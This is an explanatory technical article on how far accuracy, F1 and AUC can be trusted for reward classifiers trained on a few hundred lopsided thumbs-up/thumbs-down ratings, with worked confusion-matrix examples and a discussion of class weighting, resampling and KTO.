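# Reward models trained on small, imbalanced binary preference data: how far their accuracy, F1 and AUC can be trusted

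## What is a reward classifier, and what do accuracy, F1 and AUC measure?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a changed final layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Chatbot developers need this score because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, and people cannot rate every answer a system produces during training. So people rate some of the answers, the developers fit a reward model to those ratings, and the reward model scores the rest.

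*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the usual steps. The researchers sampled summaries of Reddit posts and asked people to pick the better of two. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the summarising system to write higher-scoring summaries. The system that learns from the reward is called the policy. A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further, by having the policy write several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

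A bad reward model gives high scores to bad answers, so before using one, a developer wants to know how well its scores agree with people's ratings. This is usually measured by a single figure (accuracy, F1 or AUC), computed on ratings not used in training. When there are only a few hundred ratings in all and most are favourable, that figure is based on a few dozen ratings, of which perhaps ten are unfavourable.

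### Single ratings and paired comparisons

Ratings come in two forms. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button yields single ratings: one prompt, one answer, one label. A reward model that learns from these is a yes/no classifier, here called a reward classifier, and its score is the estimated probability that a person would like the answer. The standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is binary cross-entropy:

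$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big], \qquad p_i = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of ratings, $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ is the answer to it. The label $z_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces a raw score $r_\theta$, the logit, which can be any number. The function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ converts it to a probability $p_i$ between 0 and 1. One of the two terms in the bracket is always zero, so the loss for a rating is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. For a liked answer, the loss is 0.11 if $p_i = 0.9$ and 2.30 if $p_i = 0.1$.

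For example, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier with this loss on a million chatbot conversations to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a reply. A label of 0 means that the user left no heart, which is weaker evidence of dislike than a thumbs-down.

The other form of rating is a comparison. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives the loss for such pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss, as part of the standard recipe:

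$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_j, y_j^{w}) - r_\theta(x_j, y_j^{l})\big)$$

$M$ is the number of pairs, $y_j^{w}$ the answer that won and $y_j^{l}$ the one that lost. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from a statistical model of contests. The model gives each item $i$ a strength $s_i > 0$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r_i}$, this chance becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The gap between two scores is therefore the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73.

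The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, while cross-entropy also depends on the level of each score. Suppose a liked answer has a raw score of 2 and a disliked answer to the same prompt has −1. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is 0.05, and the cross-entropy of the two single ratings adds up to 0.44. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.05 but raises the cross-entropy to 2.13, because the disliked answer now has a predicted probability of 0.88 of being liked.

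In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) prove that the summed cross-entropy exceeds the pairwise loss for any winner and loser, so lowering the cross-entropy also lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss. Their proof assumes that the liked and disliked answers belong to the same prompts, which is often untrue of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, for example, it gets more thumbs-up on writing prompts and more thumbs-down on coding prompts. They reweight the data to correct for this.

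How much does a developer lose by training on single ratings? Not a lot, when there are plenty of them. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it 1 or 0 according to whether it had won. The classifier trained on these leftovers was 3% less accurate at picking winners than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, went further and found that classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry models at choosing the best of 500 answers, although Bradley-Terry came out ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. (A stronger reward model stood in for the human annotators.)

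Neither result readily applies to a few hundred thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Sun and colleagues' smallest training set had 5,000 annotations. Both studies also derived their labels from pairs of one winner and one loser, so about half the labels were positive by construction.

### Fifty ratings and a confusion matrix

In an invented example, a developer tests a reward classifier on 50 ratings it was not trained on, 40 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. The base rate, the share of positive labels, is 0.80. The classifier gives each answer a probability of being liked, and the developer counts 0.5 or higher as a prediction of "liked". The predictions are right for 34 of the 40 thumbs-up and 6 of the 10 thumbs-down.

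A confusion matrix sorts the fifty by what people thought and what the model predicted:

| | Predicted liked | Predicted not liked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 34 (true positives, TP) | 6 (false negatives, FN) | 40 |
| Thumbs-down | 4 (false positives, FP) | 6 (true negatives, TN) | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 12 | 50 |

"Positive" refers to the label the developer has chosen to look for, in this case "liked". One six is the number of liked answers the model missed, and the other is the number of disliked answers it correctly identified.

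Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, (34 + 6)/50 = 0.80. (A model that called every answer liked would also get 40 right.)

Precision and recall both start from the 34 true positives and divide by different totals. Precision is the share of predicted likes that were real ones, 34/38 = 0.895. Recall is the share of real likes that the model found, 34/40 = 0.85. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two values:

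$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{68}{78} = 0.872$$

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which label counts as positive, and a reported F1 is incomplete without that information. If the developer had treated thumbs-down as the positive label, the same fifty predictions would have a precision of 6/12, a recall of 6/10 and an F1 of 0.545.

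Accuracy on the thumbs-down alone (called specificity in medical statistics) is 6/10 = 0.60. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on the two classes, (0.85 + 0.60)/2 = 0.725, so the ten thumbs-down together count as much as the forty thumbs-up.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted labels when both are written as 1s and 0s. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. The numerator is the product of the two counts of right predictions minus the product of the two counts of wrong ones, and the denominator is the square root of the product of the matrix's two row totals and two column totals.

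$$\text{MCC} = \frac{34 \times 6 - 4 \times 6}{\sqrt{40 \times 10 \times 38 \times 12}} = \frac{180}{427.1} = 0.42$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to 1, when every prediction is right. It is 0 when predictions and labels are unrelated. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, point out that MCC is high only when the predictions do well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Swapping the positive and negative labels leaves it unchanged. If a whole row or column of the matrix is empty, the formula divides by zero and MCC is undefined.

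### Counting pairs: AUC

All of these figures discard most of what the classifier produces, because an answer with a probability of 0.51 and one with 0.99 both count as "predicted liked". AUC uses the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly drawn liked answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn disliked one, with ties counting half.

Each of the 40 liked answers can be set against each of the 10 disliked ones, which makes 400 pairs. The confusion matrix settles some of them. In 34 × 6 = 204 pairs the liked answer is above the cut-off and the disliked one below it, so the order is right. In 6 × 4 = 24 pairs it is the other way round. In the remaining 172 both answers fall on the same side, and the matrix gives no hint of their order. AUC could therefore be anything from 204/400 = 0.51 to 376/400 = 0.94 for this same matrix. The example assumes that 96 of the 172 open pairs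 come out right, which makes 300 in all:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{300}{400} = 0.75$$

A model with random scores would have an AUC near 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of disliked answers wrongly predicted as liked, for every possible cut-off. The example's cut-off of 0.5 gives one point on the curve, with recall 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. The area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

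AUC depends only on order, so it is the same whether the developer uses the probabilities or the raw scores behind them. Order is also what counts when a developer uses a reward model to choose among answers. Sun and colleagues argue that a learned reward is good enough for that purpose if it ranks answers as the true reward would, no matter how inaccurate its probabilities are.

AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, the usual metric for reward models trained on comparisons, which is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. For pairwise accuracy, an annotator compared two answers to the same prompt. For AUC, the pairs are put together afterwards, so a liked poem may be paired with a disliked tax calculation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, reward models had a pairwise accuracy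 of 72.4% on the preferences of the annotators they learned from. Those annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even a good reward model can have an accuracy that looks mediocre. Pairwise accuracy has its own weaknesses, but an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down doesn't affect it, because every pair has exactly one preferred answer.

### Thresholds and base rates

Accuracy, F1 and every other figure computed from the confusion matrix require a threshold, but AUC does not. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 moves some answers from predicted positive to predicted negative, which may change these figures even though the model is the same.

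The base rate, meaning the mix of answers the classifier has to judge, can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the developer finds thirty more thumbs-down ratings and the classifier does as well on them as on the first ten. It then gets 24 of the 40 thumbs-down answers right and orders pairs as well as before.

| Metric | 40 up, 10 down | 40 up, 40 down | Needs a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
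| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.725 | yes |
| Precision | 0.895 | 0.68 | yes |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.85 | yes |
| F1 | 0.872 | 0.756 | yes |
| Accuracy on thumbs-down | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.725 | yes |
| MCC | 0.42 | 0.46 | yes |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | no |

Recall and the accuracy on thumbs-down are each calculated from a single class, so the class proportions don't affect them or balanced accuracy, which is their average. They don't affect AUC either, because it always compares one answer from each class. Accuracy, precision and F1 do depend on the proportions. MCC also changes with them, though in this case by less and in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues chose AUC for their heart-emoji classifier partly because the proportions in user feedback often shift, and they report an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations.

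### Validation set and test set

The fifty ratings were not used to fit the model's parameters, but a developer also has to choose how long to train, which saved version (checkpoint) to keep, and where to set the threshold. Data used to make those choices form a validation set. A test set is data the developer uses only after making every choice, to measure the final model. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, chose among versions of their fine-tuned language models by the reward model's scores on a validation set, and compared the finished systems on a test set of different prompts.

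The choice of held-out data also affects what a score measures. Han and colleagues took their 5,000 conversations from a period after the last training example, so that the figure would describe future users. The InstructGPT researchers split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Pairwise accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group, a drop that a random split of the ratings would not have exposed.

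With small data, the same examples tend to serve for both validation and testing. The exercises in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggest a held-out evaluation of 50 to 200 examples, small enough to run while tuning the training settings. This is sensible, but it makes those examples a validation set. The fifty ratings in the example are also a validation set if the developer consulted them even once before choosing a checkpoint or cut-off, and a developer with only a few hundred ratings in total may have no others to test on.

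## Where do small, lopsided preference datasets come from, and what does training on them do?

Few users rate a chatbot's answers. About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a Love reaction, the heart emoji that Han and colleagues trained their classifier to predict. To leave one, a user had to press and hold a message and then choose the heart. At that rate, it takes about 300,000 messages to collect 300 hearts, so a small product can run for months and collect only a few hundred ratings.

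The ratings that come in over-represent whichever users are quicker to press a button. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's answers, and satisfied users press thumbs-up 4% of the time while dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 1.5% of the time. Ten thousand answers then produce 240 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The base rate of thumbs-up among the ratings is 0.80, although users liked only 60% of the answers. Holding out fifty of these ratings in the same proportions gives the 40/10 validation set of the running example and leaves 200 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down for training.

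Reactions also come from particular users and particular conversations. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of messages on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The resulting classifier was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and its developers considered it useful only for tone and style.

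Replacing the users with AI judges doesn't fix the imbalance. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve language models score answers to 5,000 prompts, with a better and a worse answer to each. On a scale of 1 to 10, some judges gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. A developer who split such scores into likes and dislikes at the midpoint would end up with few dislikes. Two of the public rating sets in the same study, Vicuna-Eval and MT-Bench, have only 320 ratings each, with averages of 4.15 and 3.49 out of 5. (Researchers use both to test judges, not to train reward models.)

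### Silence and dislike

Thumbs-down ratings give a developer real negatives, but Han and colleagues had only messages without a heart to use as negatives. Each of their million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and the label. They upsampled the positives to 10% of the set, or 100,000 hearted messages, whereas a random million messages would have contained about 1,000. The other 900,000 examples included both replies that people disliked and replies that they found useful but didn't heart.

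Users seldom give a refusal a heart, even when refusing is right, so the classifier sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier helped only marginally. Han and colleagues kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a reaction as the product of two yes/no events: the user likes the answer, and the user acts on it, for example by copying the text. Only an answer that passes both tests gets a positive label. If $p$ is the chance that the user likes the answer and $t$ the chance that the user acts, then the chance that a silent user liked it is

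$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no reaction}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose an answer has $p = 0.8$. In casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything, $t$ might be 0.1, and the formula gives 0.72/0.92 = 0.78, so the fact that nobody copied the answer barely lowers the probability. If the prompt is a factual question and $t$ is 0.9, the same fact lowers it to 0.29. A classifier that labels both answers 0 treats them as equally bad.

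The method trains one small network to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, both on top of a frozen language model. It counts each example without a reaction as partly liked and partly disliked, in the proportions the formula gives, and updates these proportions as the estimates change. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the predictions accounted for 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15% for a classifier that treated silence as dislike. The advantage was largest when only one liked answer in ten drew a reaction, and it shrank as reactions became more common.

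Wang and colleagues simulated these reactions from datasets in which every answer had an explicit rating. In real logs, it is harder to separate liking an answer from reacting to it, because the logs record only how often people did both. A 0.8 chance of liking with a 0.1 chance of reacting produces the same 8% of reactions as the reverse. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of who liked what are correct, and a developer with a few hundred reactions can do little to check that.

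### Label errors in the smaller class

Explicit ratings contain mistakes too. People hit the wrong button, or give a thumbs-down to a correct answer that they didn't want to hear. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the fifty-rating example flip at random, in both classes alike:

| | Labelled thumbs-up | Labelled thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Truly liked (40) | 36 | 4 |
| Truly disliked (10) | 1 | 9 |
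| Total | 37 | 13 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 3% | 31% |

Suppose a dataset has 40 liked answers and 10 disliked ones, and 10% of each group is mislabelled. Four liked answers are then labelled thumbs-down, and one disliked answer is labelled thumbs-up. Four of the 13 thumbs-down labels are therefore wrong, so even a perfect classifier would appear to get only 9 of the 13 right. With 25 answers in each group, 10% of each label would be wrong.

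A 10% error rate is probably not too pessimistic. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each independently picked the wrong answer of a pair 16% of the time. But some of that disagreement was surely taste rather than error, and comparing two decent answers may be harder than rating one.

Wrong labels also have an outsized effect on training. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an answer's raw score is $p_i - z_i$, the predicted probability minus the label. If the model gives a good answer a probability of 0.9, the gradient has size 0.1 for a correct thumbs-up and 0.9, in the opposite direction, for a mistaken thumbs-down. If 200 answers deserve a thumbs-up and 50 deserve a thumbs-down, a 10% error rate means that about 20 of the 65 thumbs-down labels are mistakes of this kind.

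### The base rate as a starting point

The easiest thing for a reward classifier to learn is the proportion of likes. Consider a model that ignores the prompt and the answer and gives everything the same probability $p$. If the share of positive labels is $\pi$, its average cross-entropy and the derivative of that loss are

$$L(p) = -\big[\pi\log p + (1-\pi)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-\pi}{p(1-p)}$$

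The derivative is zero only at $p = \pi$, so the best constant prediction is the base rate. When 80% of the labels are positive, this prediction has a loss of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). A classifier that starts by giving every answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. Its loss can therefore fall from 0.69 to 0.50, which looks like progress, before the classifier has learned anything about what makes an answer good.

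This floor drops as the labels become more lopsided, from 0.33 nats with 10% positives to 0.008 with 0.1%. A model that had learned only how rare hearts are would have a loss of 0.008 on Meta's unsampled messages.

To do better, the model has to find features of the text that differ between liked and disliked answers. These differences are hard to estimate from few examples, and the precision of the estimates depends mainly on the size of the rarer class. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the developer wants to estimate the difference between its two class averages. With 200 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{1/200 + 1/50} = 0.16$. Another 200 thumbs-up would reduce it only to 0.15, but 50 more thumbs-down would reduce it to 0.12.

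A reward classifier built on a language model has thousands of such features to draw on, and some of them will separate fifty disliked answers from the rest by luck. Developers guard against this with regularisation, for example a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. For a single feature $x$ with an average of zero, an overall variance of $s^2$ and a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$, a second-order approximation of the loss around the base-rate prediction gives the learned weight:

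$$w \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,d}{\pi(1-\pi)\,s^2 + \lambda}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes. As $\lambda$ grows, $w$ shrinks to zero and every prediction returns to the base rate, if the constant term is not penalised. Imbalance strengthens this effect because $\pi(1-\pi)$ shrinks as the classes become less equal. With $s^2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.16$, the model learns 61% of the unpenalised weight on balanced data, 50% when 80% of examples are positive, and less than 1% when 0.1% are positive. Stopping training early has a similar effect because the constant term usually settles before the weights on subtler features do.

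A model whose accuracy is near the base rate may still rank answers usefully. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated patients of whom 1% had the outcome, with predictors good enough for an AUC of about 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the typical model found none of the patients with the outcome, because all its predicted probabilities were below that cut-off, however well they ranked the patients.

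### Class weights and resampling

The usual remedy is to use class weights, which make the rare class count for more in the loss. With 200 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, for example, the developer can multiply the loss on each thumbs-down by four, so that both classes carry the same total weight. The best constant prediction for the probability of a thumbs-up is then 0.5 instead of 0.8.

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. A developer can undersample, throwing away 150 of the 200 thumbs-up, or oversample, copying the thumbs-down until there are 200. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates artificial examples by interpolating between similar members of the rare class. It works on lists of numbers, so for chatbot answers the developer would have to interpolate between the model's internal representations rather than the texts.

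None of these methods adds information about disliked answers. Undersampling to 50 and 50 raises the standard error in the example above from 0.16 to 0.20, and copying leaves it unchanged. Balancing also gives label errors more weight. In the fifty-rating example with 10% of the labels flipped, wrong labels make up 10% of the total weight before balancing and 17% after, because nearly a third of the thumbs-down ratings are wrong and balancing gives thumbs-down ratings half the total weight.

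The other cost is that the predicted probabilities move. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person likes a given answer are the odds of a like in the dataset multiplied by a factor that depends on the answer. Resampling at random within each class changes only the dataset's odds, so it adds the same constant to every log-odds. When Han and colleagues raised hearts from 0.1% to 10%, the constant was

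$$\log\frac{0.10}{0.90} - \log\frac{0.001}{0.999} = -2.20 + 6.91 = 4.71$$

That multiplies the odds by 111. The remedy is to subtract 4.71 from the raw score before converting it to a probability:

| Probability learned with 10% hearts | Probability at the real rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 0.075 |

Meta's published averages differ in the expected direction. The classifier gave the baseline chatbot's replies an average probability of 0.0221, about 22 times the share of messages that received a heart in live use, although the two figures come from different prompts. The gap is harmless when choosing among replies, as Han and colleagues did with four per prompt, because only the order of the scores counts. It matters if someone reads the score as a probability, compares it with a fixed cut-off or adds it to another reward on the probability scale.

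Class weights cause the same kind of shift. If a model is flexible enough to fit the data, multiplying the loss on thumbs-down by four lowers every predicted log-odds of a thumbs-up by log 4, or about 1.39, and adding 1.39 back undoes the shift. With strong regularisation this correction is only approximate, and refitting the constant term on ratings in their original proportions is safer.

### Do the corrections help?

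Rebalancing the data mostly does not help, according to van den Goorbergh and colleagues. They compared uncorrected logistic regression with undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE in 24 simulated settings. The median AUC of the uncorrected models was never lower than that of the corrected ones, and the corrected models greatly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome. When that outcome occurred in 1% of patients, the median overestimate was at least 4.5 in log-odds, close to the 4.6 that the formula above gives for a move from 1% to 50%. Refitting the constant term on the original data removed nearly all of this error.

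They also tried the methods on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant, the same imbalance as in the fifty-rating example. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whichever method they used. At a cut-off of 0.5, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised this to about 70%. The corrections also raised it to about 70%, so the gain that people credit to rebalancing could be had by changing the original model's cut-off.

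Logistic regression with a few predictors is very different from a fine-tuned language model. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten clinical datasets and eight kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted decision trees. Rebalancing to equal classes changed the AUC by a median of 0.01 or less and made the predicted probabilities worse. In a dataset with fewer than 200 deaths among 5,636 people, undersampling cut the AUC from 0.73 to 0.65 and SMOTE cut it to 0.62, which is the result that should most worry a developer with few thumbs-down ratings. The one clear gain, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling 3.7 million blood-sugar readings, a set so large that discarding data did little harm.

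There are still reasons to use the corrections. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues quote textbook authors who point out that standard classifiers often get almost none of the rare class right, and many developers do use the default cut-off. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which a more varied form of oversampling improved the detection of rare deaths. It also cites a review that found that the effects of resampling depend on the setting. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal classes, and they acknowledge that milder ratios might do less damage and that their results may not apply to extremely small datasets.

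Saving computation is probably the best argument for what Meta did. At the natural rate, only about one training batch of 128 messages in eight would contain a heart, and the developers would have to process 100 million messages to see 100,000 hearts. Leaving out most of the messages without a reaction saves nearly all of that computation and loses little, since each one provides little information about what people dislike. A dataset of 200 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down offers no such saving, so its developer has little reason to throw ratings away, and should test class weights before adopting them.

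### Training a policy directly on lopsided feedback

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the ratings themselves. One of them, by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, has separate weights for desirable and undesirable examples built into its loss. The method computes an implied reward $r$ for each answer, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become under the policy than under the original model. It compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, which is an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall:

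$$\ell = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{desirable answer}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{undesirable answer}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5. For 200 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down with $\lambda_D = 1$, that puts $\lambda_U$ between 2.7 and 4. They found the range by experiment, and suggest weighting the undesirable examples more heavily when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

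One test of the method on lopsided data removed up to 90% of the desirable examples from a balanced dataset and raised $\lambda_D$, the weight on desirable examples, to 13.33 to compensate. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model still did better than one trained on the full data with DPO, a standard method for paired comparisons. The result is encouraging, but the test made desirable examples scarce, whereas real feedback usually has more thumbs-up than thumbs-down, and it kept all the undesirable examples. The weights also need to be chosen carefully, because halving $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 0.5 on balanced data lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5.

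KTO's loss can limit the harm from noisy labels because its sigmoid is flat at both ends, so an example with an extreme implied reward has almost no influence on training. If a good answer is mistakenly given a thumbs-down and the policy already strongly favours it, the label has little effect under KTO, whereas it would have the most effect under cross-entropy. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO may also largely ignore examples that are correctly labelled but hard to learn. When there are only fifty thumbs-down, some of these hard examples are likely to be the ones the developer needs most.

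Imbalance can also skew the reference point. In the method of Jung and colleagues, this point is meant to sit midway between the rewards of liked and disliked answers. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, point out that an average over a whole training batch drifts towards the more common class. If liked answers have an average reward of 2 and disliked ones −2, the midpoint is 0, but the average over a 40/10 mix is 1.2, and many liked answers then fall below it. Ma and colleagues instead keep a separate running average for each class and take the mean of the two. The running averages also carry over from one batch to the next, which helps because a batch of eight from such a mix has a 17% chance of containing no disliked answers.

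In their experiments this made training less sensitive to the class ratio, and it helped most when a user had little data. But they were adapting language models to individual users, with other people's writing as the negatives, and in that comparison they varied the ratio of negatives to positives only between 0.5 and 1.5. A dataset with four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down has a ratio of 0.25, well outside that range.

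## How can a model that always predicts the majority class score well?

A classifier that has learned only the base rate gives every answer in the fifty-rating example a 0.80 probability of being liked. With a cut-off of 0.5, it predicts "liked" every time. It is right about the 40 thumbs-up and wrong about the 10 thumbs-down, so its accuracy is 0.80. The classifier in the example, which correctly identified six of the ten thumbs-down answers, also has an accuracy of 0.80.

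A constant predictor gives every answer the same label and the same score. It can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so it is useless as a reward, but it can still have high accuracy and an even higher F1.

### Scores at different base rates

Let $p$ be the base rate among $N$ ratings. A model that always predicts "liked" has $pN$ true positives and $(1-p)N$ false positives. It never predicts "not liked", so it has no true negatives and no false negatives. Its accuracy is therefore $p$. Its precision is also $p$, because all $N$ predictions are "liked" and $pN$ of them are right. Its recall is 1. Putting the same counts into the formula for F1 gives

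$$F_1 = \frac{2pN}{2pN + (1-p)N} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This F1 is always higher than the accuracy, unless $p$ is 0 or 1. It is below 1 by $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is about half the share of thumbs-down when thumbs-down are rare. With 10% thumbs-down, for example, F1 is 0.947.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's recall on thumbs-up answers (1) and on thumbs-down answers (0), which is 0.5 at any base rate. AUC is also 0.5, because the model gives every answer the same score and ties count as half.

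Some papers also report average precision. This metric averages the precision at each step as the cut-off falls from the highest score, weighting each step by the recall it adds. A constant predictor gives every answer the same score, so there is only one step, from accepting no answers to accepting all of them. The precision at that step is $p$, so average precision is also $p$. If $p$ is 0.80, an average precision of 0.80 may mean that the model has learned nothing.

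MCC comes out as 0/0. Chicco and Jurman settle the matter by putting a tiny number $\varepsilon$ in the two empty cells of the confusion matrix and letting it shrink. With 40 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, this gives

$$\text{MCC} \approx \frac{40\varepsilon - 10\varepsilon}{\sqrt{50 \times 40 \times 10 \times 2\varepsilon}} = 0.15\sqrt{\varepsilon} \to 0$$

so the usual convention of reporting 0 is a reasonable one.

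| Always "liked" | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.8 | $p$ = 0.9 | $p$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.947 | 0.974 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MCC (by convention) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

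A model that labels every item positive gets an F1 of 0.667 even on balanced data, so an F1 in the sixties is no evidence of skill. On some benchmarks for detecting alignment failures, flagging every item gives an F1 between 0.82 and 0.97.

### Why F1 can favour the constant predictor

In the fifty-rating example, the constant predictor ties with the classifier on accuracy and beats it on F1, 0.889 to 0.872. Both models make ten mistakes. The constant predictor lets through all ten bad answers, while the classifier lets through four and wrongly rejects six good ones. F1 depends only on the number of mistakes and the number of true positives:

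$$\frac{2 \times 40}{2 \times 40 + 10} = 0.889 \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times 34}{2 \times 34 + 10} = 0.872$$

This formula leaves out true negatives, which here are the six answers the classifier correctly labeled as bad. If two models are equally accurate on the same data, the one with more true positives has the higher F1, even if it predicts "liked" for every answer.

Suppose the classifier correctly rejects $k$ disliked answers and wrongly rejects $m$ liked ones. It beats the constant predictor on accuracy if $k > m$, and on F1 if it meets the stricter condition $k > m/p$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are liked. If it wrongly rejects six liked answers, it must correctly reject seven disliked ones to beat the constant predictor on accuracy and eight to beat it on F1. Two would be enough for balanced accuracy.

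Trained models can also score below this majority-class baseline. Chicco and Jurman tested five kinds of classifier on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. One, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, had an average F1 of 0.75, while calling everyone ill would have given about 0.78. Yet the support vector machine recognised 40% of the healthy people, and its MCC was 0.29.

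### Random guessing as a baseline

A score is easier to judge beside that of a model with no skill, but there are several such models to choose from. One could guess at random, calling $c$ of the answers liked. If $a$ answers really are liked, the expected number of true positives is $cp$, and the expected F1 is

$$E(F_1) = \frac{2cp}{a + c}$$

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) uses this expression to prove that a model with no information gets the highest expected F1 by predicting everything positive. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2ap/(a+c)^2$, which is always positive, so each extra "liked" prediction raises expected F1. In the fifty-rating example, predicting "liked" for 25 items chosen at random gives an expected F1 of 0.615, predicting it for 40 gives 0.80, and predicting it for all 50 gives 0.889. A developer who sets a weak model's cut-off to maximise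 F1 will therefore tend to produce a nearly constant predictor.

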